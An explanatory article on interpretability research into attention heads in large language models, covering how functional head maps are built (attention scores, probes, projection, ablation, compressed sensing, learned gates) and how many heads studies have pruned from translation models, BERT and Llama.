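# Using maps of attention-head functions to guide the pruning and fine-tuning of large language models

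## What is an attention head, and what is a functional head map?

An attention head is one of the small parallel units inside the attention layers of a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. A model of modest size has about a thousand of them. Each head gathers information from earlier parts of a text and adds it to the model's representation of the current part. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, have found heads with recognisable functions. For example, some repeat earlier phrases, and others fetch a number in a sum. A functional head map is a list or table of such findings for one model, which gives each head a score or label for one or more functions. People who want to shrink a model, or retrain it with little compute, would like to know whether they can use such a map to choose which heads to remove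 or retrain.

### One token's way through a model

A language model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, numbers, punctuation marks) and predicts each token from the ones before it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced the prompt "226 − 68 =" through Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. The prompt has four tokens, and the model must produce the answer, 158, at the last one, the equals sign.

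At every position the model keeps a running vector, which in Llama-3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. At the equals sign, this vector starts as the embedding of "=", a stored vector that contains no information about 226 or 68. In each of the 32 layers, the attention heads compute vectors from this position and the earlier ones, and the model adds them to the running vector. The model then adds the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

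Since an MLP works on one position at a time, only attention can bring the two numbers to the equals sign. Nikankin and colleagues found three heads that do most of this copying for all four arithmetic operations. L2H2 (layer 2, head 2, both counted from zero) copies from the operator, L15H13 from the second operand and L16H21 from the first. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards do the calculation. Many of their neurons respond to a rough pattern, such as a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and each slightly raises the scores of the matching answers. So a head labelled "arithmetic" on a map of this model supplies an input to the calculation but doesn't perform it.

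### The formula for one head

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. A head $h$ multiplies this vector by three weight matrices to get a query $q_j = W_Q^h x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K^h x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V^h x_j$. At position $i$ it compares its query with the keys of all positions up to $i$:

$$A^h_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

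This is the softmax function. It turns the query-key products into positive weights that add up to one, with most of the weight on the positions whose keys match the query best. The number $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, and dividing by its square root keeps the products in a range where training works. The head then mixes the values by these weights and uses a fourth matrix, the output projection, to bring the short mixed vector back to the width of the stream:

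$$\text{out}^h_i = W_O^h\, r^h_i, \qquad r^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, v_j$$

Queries and keys determine where a head's information comes from, while values and the output projection determine what information the head moves. At the equals sign, L15H13 places nearly all its attention weight on the token "68".

The usual way to write an attention layer hides how separate the heads are. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give that standard form: stack the mixed vectors of all heads into one long vector and multiply by one large output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes a sum:

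$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1_i \\ \vdots \\ r^H_i \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r^h_i$$

Each head's output is a separate term in a sum, so an experimenter can switch off one head without changing the outputs of the others in that layer. Every later head and MLP, however, receives a changed stream. The model also rescales the stream before each step (layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues leave out of their simplified description). Switching off a head therefore does more than subtract its term from the final result.

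### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Ablation means switching a head off during a test run without changing any weights. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. Later layers may then receive inputs unlike those in training, so some researchers prefer mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of examples. A milder intervention leaves the head running but blocks part of its input. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) sets a head's query-key products to minus infinity at speech positions, so the softmax shifts the attention to the rest of the context.

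The choice between zero and mean sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off the five heads their method ranked highest for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the same Meta model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference well within the variation between runs.

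Whether removed heads are replaced with means or zeros probably matters more when nearly all heads are removed at once. Nikankin and colleagues kept six heads and all the MLPs of Llama-3-8B, replaced every other head with its mean, and still preserved about 97 percent of the normalised score of the correct answer in addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needed twenty heads. Bair and colleagues kept only their task-specific heads, set the rest to zero, and got poor results. The tasks differ, since a word problem requires much more than a four-token sum. But Nikankin and colleagues also took their means over arithmetic prompts, position by position, so these means still carry information that zeros don't, namely whatever all arithmetic prompts have in common, such as the fact that a number should come next.

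### Heads that share keys and values

The formula above gives every head its own keys and values. A model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while generating text, so many recent models use fewer sets of them to save memory. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of key and value weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Four query heads therefore form a key-value group, and the stored keys and values take a quarter of the memory that 32 separate sets per layer would need. When researchers say that this model has 1,024 heads, they mean query heads (32 layers × 32 heads per layer).

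The grouping limits what deleting a head can remove. L15H13 shares its keys and values with L15H12, L15H14 and L15H15. Deleting it removes its query weights and its block of the output matrix, but the key and value weights have to stay for the other three. The grouping also makes it less clear whether a label describes a single head or its group. Bair and colleagues found that three of the top five heads for arithmetic in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B are in the same group (L11H13, L11H14 and L11H15). They suggest that a skill may depend on the shared keys and values, with several heads using them in parallel.

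### What a map looks like

Four kinds of head come up again and again in this literature.

- An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". The definition comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.
- A retrieval head carries information from the relevant place in a long context to the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, count a head as retrieving when the token with most of its attention is the very token that the model is writing, a criterion that *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) keeps. Only about 3 to 6 percent of heads passed their threshold.
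- A sink head puts most of its attention on the first token and contributes little to the output. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to fetch has to put its weight somewhere.
- An arithmetic-operand head copies a number in a sum to the position where the answer will appear, as L15H13 and L16H21 do.

These labels describe what a head usually does, but its behaviour can change with the input. Wu and colleagues noticed that when a model hallucinated an answer instead of retrieving it from the text, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as sink heads do.

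Maps vary widely in size. *HydraHead* (2026) cites a study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, as the standard worked example. That study sorted 26 heads into seven classes for a single task, working out which of two people named in a sentence is the indirect object. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) scores every head of Llama-3.1-8B-instruct on each of eight reasoning functions and finds only a few high scores per function. The small map below uses measurements by Bair and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B. Each number is the change, in percentage points, after zero-ablating that head alone.

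| Head | Label | GSM8K (word problems) | MBPP (short programs) | Swearing | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1H29 | universal | −77.3 | −58.4 | −0.3 | −37.9 |
| L1H31 | universal | −77.2 | −13.6 | −16.7 | −25.8 |
| L0H31 | universal; attends to the first token | −9.1 | −25.6 | −12.5 | −13.2 |
| L15H13 | second operand | −28.1 | no figure | no figure | 0.0 |
| L11H2 | swearing | no figure | no figure | −81.8 | −0.2 |

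The general column averages four common benchmarks of knowledge and language understanding. Bair and colleagues measured swearing by counting the swear words in answers to twelve requests for them. The head names in the last two rows are inferred from the order of the paper's rankings, because the paper reports those drops for the top-ranked head of each task without naming it.

L15H13 and L11H2 are task-specific heads, since removing either one damages one capability much more than the others. Removing a universal head, such as L1H29, damages nearly every capability. Without L1H29, the model's GSM8K score falls from 78.5 percent to about 1 percent, because on many problems it repeats one sentence of its working over and over. The label "universal" is still slightly too strong, since removing L1H29 barely affects swearing. L0H31 looks like a sink head from its attention pattern, so one would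 expect it to be expendable, but the model loses 25.6 points on programming without it. The numbers in this table come from removing heads and measuring the damage, whereas the induction and retrieval labels come from observing where heads attend, and the two methods may give different results.

### Four operations that people call pruning

The word "pruning" causes much confusion about removing heads because some papers use it to describe ablating heads in a test. Wu and colleagues write of "completely pruning retrieval heads", and *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports "head pruning experiments" on two layers of the first LLaMA model. In both cases, the weights stayed in place and the model became no smaller or faster.

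Structured pruning permanently removes whole units, such as heads or layers, and leaves smaller matrices. Deleting a single head's block of $W_O$ removes the same term from the sum as zero ablation does, so the pruned and ablated models give the same outputs before any retraining. Zero ablation is therefore a fair way to predict the effect of deleting a head without retraining. Mean ablation predicts the effect of a slightly different change, replacing the head's output with a constant vector.

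Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero throughout the model. Every head remains, and its matrices keep their shape but contain zeros where weights were removed. Sparsity is the share of weights or heads removed, so a model at 50 percent sparsity may have lost half its heads or none, depending on the kind of pruning.

The word "pruning" also appears in work on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. There it can mean freezing, in which the chosen heads continue to learn while all other weights keep their values. This reduces the number of weights that training has to update but removes nothing from the model. Below, "pruning" means permanent removal, and the other two operations are called "ablation" and "freezing".

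Two more terms belong to the practice of pruning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

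Calibration data are the examples used to measure which parts of a model are important before pruning. Bair and colleagues used 100 GSM8K problems to find their mathematics heads. Different examples could give a different ranking, and *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) tested this for heads that separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. It picked the top eight heads using general-knowledge questions, then repeated the search with biomedical, financial and fact-checking data. At least six of the eight stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of examples matters little for one narrow function with a clear score, but it is weak evidence about a broad function such as reasoning.

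A map with reliable labels could help guide both pruning and fine-tuning. A company that uses a model only to answer questions about its own documents could keep the universal and retrieval heads, delete those used for arithmetic or programming, and perhaps run a smaller model without noticing any loss. A team that wants better arithmetic could train only the operand heads, which would cost less than training the whole model and might leave its other abilities unchanged.

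## How is a functional head map made?

Observing heads without changing them gives only correlational evidence of what they do, since a head may show the right pattern without the answer depending on it. Changing a head and checking the model's answers gives causal evidence but usually requires much more computation, because testing a thousand heads separately takes a thousand rounds of tests. Several newer methods are designed to reduce this computation.

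### Scores from attention patterns

The cheapest maps come from attention weights, because a model computes the weights of all its heads every time it reads a text. To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues give the model a random sequence of tokens and then the same sequence again. Suppose the sequence has $n$ tokens. When the model reads token $t$ for the second time, at position $n+t$, an induction head should attend to position $t+1$, which holds the token that came next the first time. In its simplest form, the prefix-matching score is the average weight that the head puts there:

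$$\text{PM}(h) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} A^h_{n+t,\;t+1}$$

The tokens are random so that only the repetition can explain the head's attention. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "sat" after "cat" because "sat" is a plausible next word, but in a random sequence no next token is more plausible than another.

An induction head must also make the token it attends to more likely, which Olsson and colleagues call copying. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads with good prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores, meaning that they attend to the right token but make it less likely. A map made from attention patterns alone would mislabel these as induction heads.

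The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues works on longer texts. They hide a sentence in thousands of words of irrelevant text, ask a question that only this sentence answers, and record attention while the model writes the answer. With $a$ for the set of tokens in the hidden answer and $g_h$ for the set of tokens that head $h$ copies (those that get its largest attention weight just as the model writes them), the score is

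$$\text{Retrieval}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap a|}{|a|}$$

A head that copies seven tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.7.

This formula counts only literal copying, as Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, point out. If a head helps the model find a passage and the model then paraphrases it, the head may get no credit. They propose to add up the attention that flows from the tokens of the question $q$ to the tokens of the relevant passages $D^*$:

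$$\text{QR}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d \in D^*}\;\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in d} A^h_{ij}$$

Computing this score doesn't require the model to write an answer, but someone has to mark which passages are relevant. Seventy questions about long chat histories were enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score are also in the top 32 by the older score. Both sets of heads are called "retrieval heads", so a map should specify which score was used to identify them.

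Neither score measures whether the answer depends on the head. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) separates three possible meanings of a head's function. The head may attend to a certain word, the model may do worse when the head can't attend to that word, or the model may do better when the head attends to it more. The paper tested these on translations in which the right word depends on an earlier sentence, as when choosing a pronoun's gender. A head's average attention to the relevant word did not reliably predict its effect on the translation.

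### Probes on head outputs

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input. For *Cognitive Mirrors*, the research team first needed inputs with known functions. They took 750 questions from five reasoning datasets and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, split each into subquestions. A word problem about collecting shells might begin with "How many shells did Laurie collect?" (retrieval) and continue with "What is a third of 36?" (mathematical calculation). Each subquestion got one of eight labels:

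- retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding or syntactic understanding
- mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference or decision-making

Three human annotators then discarded incoherent splits and corrected labels, which left 570 questions with 3,402 subquestions.

Next, the model under study answers each subquestion, with the earlier subquestions and answers in its context. Another OpenAI model picks the five most informative tokens of the answer, and the team averages each head's output over those tokens. They append the average over all heads in the same layer to give the classifier information about the layer. A linear projection reduces the dimension of these vectors, and a two-layer MLP learns to predict the label. The team uses four fifths of the data for training and one fifth for validation.

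The classifier predicts a function from the heads, but a map needs a score for each head. The team therefore computes

$$I^{(c)}_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat y_c}{\partial \bar x_h}\cdot \bar x_h\right]$$

where $\bar x_h$ is the averaged vector of head $h$ and $\hat y_c$ is the classifier's score for function $c$. The derivative measures how strongly the classifier's score reacts to a small change in the head's vector, and multiplying by the vector itself gives a rough estimate of how much the head contributed. To turn scores into labels, the team sorts the heads by score and cuts the list where the curve flattens. In Llama-3.1-8B-instruct this gives 59 heads for calculation and 139 for inference.

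A weakness of this method is that $I^{(c)}_h$ describes what the classifier depends on, and the language model may never use the same information. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) repeats this long-standing objection to probes. The result also varies with the classifier, since a simple one can miss information and a powerful one can learn accidental regularities. For example, subquestions about calculation presumably contain more numbers than the others, so a classifier could recognise them from heads that only encode digits. Each subquestion also has a single label, though many need more than one function, as the *Cognitive Mirrors* team acknowledges. After using the probe, the team also tested the top-ranked heads by ablating them.

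### Projecting a head's output onto the answer

The token scores at the end of a model are called logits. They come from the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$: the logit of $t$ is the product of $u_t$ with the (rescaled) residual stream. Since a head's output is one term in the stream, researchers can multiply it by the same vector:

$$c_h(t) = u_t \cdot W_O^h\, r^h_i$$

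If $c_h(t)$ is large, the head pushes the model directly towards answering $t$. Olsson and colleagues measure copying this way, with $t$ as the attended token. They first subtract the average over the vocabulary, because raising all logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Applying the unembedding to an intermediate vector like this is called the logit lens.

A single prompt gives a noisy picture, so *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to many prompts at once. Its algorithm searches the vocabulary for the token vector that best matches a head's outputs over a whole dataset, then repeats the search on the part of the outputs still unmatched. In the open model Mistral-7B, the first five tokens found for L25H14 are all names of months, and those for L24H20 are British, American, European, German and English.

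To rank heads for a chosen concept, Basile and colleagues restrict the vocabulary to a list of relevant words, such as country names, and measure how much of the variation in each head's output these words can explain. To check the ranking, they reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs, which hurt questions about countries more than other questions. Doing the same to the top heads ranked by the plain logit lens affected both kinds of questions about equally, so those heads weren't specific to countries.

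Projection measures only a head's direct effect on the answer. In a model without MLPs, this is nearly all of its effect, because the logits are (apart from rescaling) a sum of one term per head and one term for the current token. In an ordinary model, a head can also affect the answer through later layers. For example, L15H13 only supplies the second operand to the MLPs that calculate the answer, so a projection onto the answer could rank it low even though the calculation depends on it.

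### Ablation, one head at a time

Ablation measures a head's effect by any route. For a task $T$ and a model $M$, the score of head $h$ is the loss of accuracy when that head is off:

$$\Delta_h T = \text{Acc}_T(M) - \text{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$$

Bair and colleagues describe two searches based on this score. A one-pass search ablates each head alone and selects the $k$ heads that cause the largest drops. On Llama-3.1-8B this takes 1,024 evaluations, one per head. A greedy search starts the same way, but selects only the head that causes the largest drop. It leaves that head ablated, tests all the others again, and repeats this until it has selected $k$ heads. Selecting five heads takes about 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations.

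Each evaluation is a full test, which for mathematics has 100 problems, so the greedy search requires the model to solve about half a million word problems. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a complete set of ablations grows faster than model size, in proportion to the number of parameters to the power 1.33, because a bigger model has more heads and each test takes longer.

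Olsson and colleagues describe how even this direct test can mislead. If an MLP takes its input from two heads but works nearly as well with one, each head alone gets a score near zero, although removing both would do serious damage. A greedy search finds such a pair only if it happens to select one of the two for another reason. The test can also overstate a head's importance, because removing a head can shift the inputs of later neurons out of their usual range and break them, even if the head did nothing useful for the task.

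A drop in accuracy also doesn't show what information the head was carrying. Activation patching tests this more precisely by replacing a head's output with its output on another prompt. Nam and colleagues describe a prompt containing ten words, each paired with its opposite. The experimenter shuffles the answers so that the pairs no longer match, then replaces one head's output with its output on the original prompt. If the model recovers the right answer, that head carries information about what the task is. The seven-class map of GPT-2 small comes from work of this kind. Activation patching requires carefully matched prompts, which are hard to write for open-ended mathematics, where two problems may have almost nothing in common.

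Gradients can reduce the number of interventions. Maka and colleagues studied what happens when a head is made to put 99 percent of its attention on a relevant word. Testing every combination of head and word would take thousands of interventions. They instead used gradients to compute how a tiny increase in each attention weight would change the model's error. One backward pass per example gives this for all heads. They then ran the full intervention only on the most promising combinations, which saved more than 96 percent of the computation.

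The shortcut's accuracy depends heavily on how one defines the error. In the small translation model EuroLLM 1.7B, ranking the combinations by the usual training loss gave an average precision of only 0.005, where 1 is perfect. A loss that compares the right word with the best wrong one reached 0.54. Even a good gradient predicts only the effect of a small change, so Maka and colleagues still run the intervention itself on the candidates.

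### Compressed sensing

Most heads matter little to any one task, so a one-pass search uses nearly all its evaluations on irrelevant heads. Bair and colleagues instead switch off groups of heads, then work out which heads in each group caused the damage. The mathematics comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a long list of numbers from few measurements when nearly all the numbers are zero.

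Let $N$ be the number of heads and $M$ the number of test runs. The matrix $\Phi$ has a row for each run and a column for each head, with a 1 where that head is off in that run and a 0 elsewhere. The vector $y$ contains the measured accuracies, and $x$ contains the unknown effect of each head. The model of the experiment is then

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with all heads on and $\varepsilon$ is everything that the sum doesn't explain. With fewer runs than heads, infinitely many vectors $x$ fit the data. The Lasso, a standard form of regression, chooses among them:

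$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a bad fit. The second adds up the absolute sizes of all effects, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and so favours solutions in which most effects are exactly zero. Removing the heads with the most negative values in $\hat x$ reduces task performance the most.

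This relies on two assumptions. Sparsity means that only a few heads, $k$ of them, matter much for the task. Additivity means that the damage from removing several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from removing each. The number of runs needed is then on the order of $k \log(N/k)$. Doubling the number of heads doubles the computation for a one-pass search but adds only a few runs here. Bair and colleagues treat this result as motivation rather than a guarantee, because a neural network isn't linear.

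### A toy example with eight heads

Suppose a model with eight heads, A to H, scores 80 percent on a test. The experimenter doesn't know that removing D lowers the score by 30 points, removing G lowers it by 20, and removing any of the other six has no effect. A one-pass search needs eight evaluations. The following design uses five, and each head is off in exactly two of them.

| Run | Heads off | Accuracy | Change from 80 |
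|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | A, D, E | 50 | −30 |
| 3 | B, D, F, G | 30 | −50 |
| 4 | C, F, H | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | E, G, H | 60 | −20 |

If we assume for the moment that removing a head never helps, we can solve this by hand. Nothing happened in runs 1 and 4, which clears A, B, C, F and H. That leaves D, E and G, with three equations:

$$x_D + x_E = -30, \qquad x_D + x_G = -50, \qquad x_E + x_G = -20$$

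The only solution is $x_D = -30$, $x_E = 0$ and $x_G = -20$.

Without that assumption, other answers fit the five runs equally well. For instance, A could cost 10 points, D 20, F 10 and G 20, while removing C *gains* 10. In run 1 the effects of A and C would cancel, and in run 4 those of C and F. The Lasso decides between the two by total size. The absolute effects in the first solution add up to 50 and in the second to 70, so it picks the first. (With a positive $\lambda$ it also shrinks the two effects slightly towards zero, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

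The example also shows how additivity can fail. Suppose B and H could each perform the other's function, and turning both off would make the model fail. No run has both off, so the five accuracies would be the same and both heads would score zero. A one-pass search would also miss them.

### From eight heads to 1,024

Bair and colleagues found mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B with 100 runs, switching off 2 percent of the heads, about 20, in each run. Each head was off in only about two runs. That can be enough to tell most heads apart, because 100 runs form 4,950 pairs, several times the number of heads. Switching off many more heads at a time would give more measurements of each head, but would damage the model so badly that the effect of a single head would disappear.

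They tried two ways of filling the matrix. The first turns each head off with a fixed probability in each run, so some heads get more measurements than others by chance. The second, stratified sampling, gives every head about the same number of measurements and proved more stable.

The search took 100 to 400 evaluations, depending on the task and the sampling, compared with 1,024 for a one-pass search and 5,120 for a greedy search. Disabling the top five mathematics heads found by the stratified version did about as much damage as disabling the five from the one-pass search, and somewhat less than disabling the five from the greedy search.

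These counts leave out tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with every combination of 100, 200 or 300 runs and 1, 2 or 5 percent of heads switched off, then keeping the setting that finds the heads whose removal does the most damage. Those nine searches take 1,800 evaluations in total, more than a one-pass search of this model. The method therefore saves evaluations only for someone who can reuse known settings or has a much larger model. Reuse seems feasible, since the final settings for all six models in the study use 100 to 200 runs with 1 to 5 percent of heads off.

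The regression also can't separate mathematics heads from universal heads, because removing either kind lowers the mathematics score. Bair and colleagues repeat the search for several tasks and exclude the heads that appear repeatedly. The regression includes interactions between heads in the error term $\varepsilon$. ProxySPEX, a related method, estimates these interactions explicitly, but its developers used 5,000 evaluations for each set of three layers.

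### A learned gate for each head

Causal head gating, the method of Nam and colleagues, replaces the on-off switch with a dial. Every head gets a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its mixed vector $r^h_i$ just before the output projection. A gate of 1 leaves the head as it is, and a gate of 0 is zero ablation. The model's own weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to minimise

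$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, g) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(g_h)$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss on the task's examples, each with a prompt $x$ and a target text $y$. Minimizing it opens the gates of heads that help with the task and closes the gates of heads that interfere. But if a head has no effect on the task, this term does not move its gate, so a gate near 1 could mean either that the head is essential or that training never moved the gate.

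The second term settles this. The function $\sigma^{-1}(g) = \log\frac{g}{1-g}$, clipped to avoid infinite values, rises with $g$, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continue from that starting point twice, once in each direction, to get $G^+$ and $G^-$. The push is weak compared with the prediction loss, so it mostly moves the gates of heads that don't matter.

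| Role | Gate in $G^+$ (push towards keeping) | Gate in $G^-$ (push towards removing) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

A head with gates of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, has an irrelevance score of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

This method takes little compute for a causal method. Llama-3.1-8B needs 1,024 gates, and fitting them takes minutes. The method also works with any examples that have a target text, including multi-step worked solutions, so nobody has to label functions or write matched prompts.

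However, labelling a head as facilitating does not show what it computes. On antonym problems with ten worked examples in the prompt, the method marks both the heads that infer the task from the examples and the heads that produce the antonym. Nam and colleagues separate these with a contrastive version, which fits one set of gates so that the model stays good at antonyms when the prompt states the task in words but becomes bad at them when the prompt only gives examples. The heads whose gates close are needed for learning from examples.

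All the gates are fitted together, so a head's score depends on which other heads are open. This partly accounts for the backup pairs that single ablations miss, but it also means that a head's role can change when the gates are refitted from a different random start, so Nam and colleagues recommend several fits.

### The methods compared

In the table, an evaluation is one run through all the test questions, and the counts are for a model with 1,024 heads.

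| Method | Data needed | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching (Olsson and colleagues) | repeated random tokens | one forward pass per sequence, for all heads at once | correlational |
| Retrieval score (Wu and colleagues) | long texts with a hidden answer | one written answer per text, for all heads at once | correlational |
| Question-to-passage attention (Zhang and colleagues) | questions with the relevant passages marked | one forward pass per question, for all heads at once | correlational |
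| Probe (*Cognitive Mirrors*) | thousands of subquestions labelled by function | one written answer per subquestion, plus training a classifier | correlational |
| Projection onto tokens (Basile and colleagues) | prompts and a list of answer words | one forward pass per prompt, plus the word search for each head | correlational; covers only the direct push on the answer |
| Activation patching | matched pairs of prompts | one run per head for each pair | causal |
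| Gradient screening, then intervention (Maka and colleagues) | examples with right and wrong answers and the relevant words marked | one backward pass per example, plus tests of the best candidates | causal for the heads tested |
| One-pass ablation | test questions with automatic scoring | 1,024 evaluations | causal, for each head alone |
| Greedy ablation | the same | 5,120 evaluations for five heads | causal, given the heads already off |
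| Compressed sensing (Bair and colleagues) | the same | 100 to 400 evaluations, plus up to 1,800 for tuning | causal, if the effects roughly add up |
| Causal head gating (Nam and colleagues) | prompts with target texts | minutes per fit, with several fits advisable | causal, relative to the other gates |

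## How many heads can be removed before a model gets worse?

The reported share of heads that can be removed ranges from about 6 percent to over 90 percent. Much of this spread seems to come from differences in the test, the model, and whether the remaining weights could adapt after the heads were removed. Pruning doesn't require a functional map, and most work on removing heads either ranks them by their effect on a test score or uses no label except "inactive". A map would have to work better than these methods to be worth making.

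### Translation models and BERT

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested two trained models. The first translated English into French. It has a six-layer encoder that processes the English sentence and a six-layer decoder that produces the French one, with 16 heads in every attention layer. Encoder self-attention relates the English words to each other, decoder self-attention does the same for the French words produced so far, and encoder-decoder attention brings information from the encoder to the decoder. The second model was BERT, a Google model with 144 heads that classifies text instead of continuing it. The team had fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

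The first experiment removed one head at a time by setting its output to zero. Only 8 of the 96 encoder self-attention heads made a statistically significant difference to the BLEU score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. For four of those eight, removing the head raised the score.

In "Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?", Michel et al. (2019) also switched off all heads but one in a single layer, keeping whichever head gave the best score on its own. BERT showed no significant loss in any layer. Most layers of the translation model also needed only one head, but keeping just one in the last encoder-decoder attention layer lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points from 36.05.

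Neither test shows what happens when heads are missing from many layers at once. To choose heads for that, Michel and colleagues imagined a switch $\xi_h$ that multiplies the output of head $h$ and normally stands at 1. The importance of the head is the average sensitivity of the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ to this switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

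A forward and a backward pass over the examples $x$ give this number for every head at once. Without the absolute value, a head that reduces the error on some examples and increases it on others could average out near zero. Ranking heads this way was faster than ablating each one separately and gave better results.

About 20 percent of the translation model's heads and 40 percent of BERT's could be removed, lowest-ranked first, with no noticeable loss and no retraining. Beyond that, scores dropped sharply. Most heads could therefore be removed individually, when the others could make up for the loss, but not all at once. The translation model was again most sensitive to losing encoder-decoder attention. Removing more than 60 percent of those heads ruined the translations, whereas either kind of self-attention could lose 80 percent and still leave a BLEU score of around 30.

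Deleting half of BERT's heads made the model up to 17.5 percent faster on large batches, but only 2 percent faster when it processed one example at a time.

### Learned gates, and the heads that survived

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) let a model adapt while they removed its heads. Their main model translated English into Russian and had 48 encoder heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$, much as Nam and colleagues later did, but continued to train the encoder's weights along with the gates.

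The natural penalty for such training is the number of open gates. That number changes in whole steps, so gradient descent can't use it. Voita and colleagues therefore made each gate random, with a learned probability of being exactly zero, and penalised the expected number of open gates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads. In practice, every gate ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed, so the team could either keep or delete each head.

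On a standard collection of translated text, keeping 10 of the 48 encoder heads was enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, keeping 4 heads was enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. The decoder's weights were frozen during this experiment so that the decoder could not compensate for the removed heads.

Voita and colleagues had also labelled the heads by their attention patterns. They called a head positional if it gave its largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90 percent of the time. They called it syntactic if it connected words such as a verb and its object clearly more often than a guess based on typical distance would. In each model, one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

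With 17 heads left, the pruned encoder still had heads for all of these functions, and the positional and syntactic ones were pruned last. The pruning did not use the labels, so this is decent evidence that recognisable heads tend to be the important ones, at least in a translation encoder. When the team pruned further, some positional heads began to track syntax as well, which can only happen if their weights are still being trained. The 10-head result therefore shows how few heads suffice after retraining, not how many were unused in the original model.

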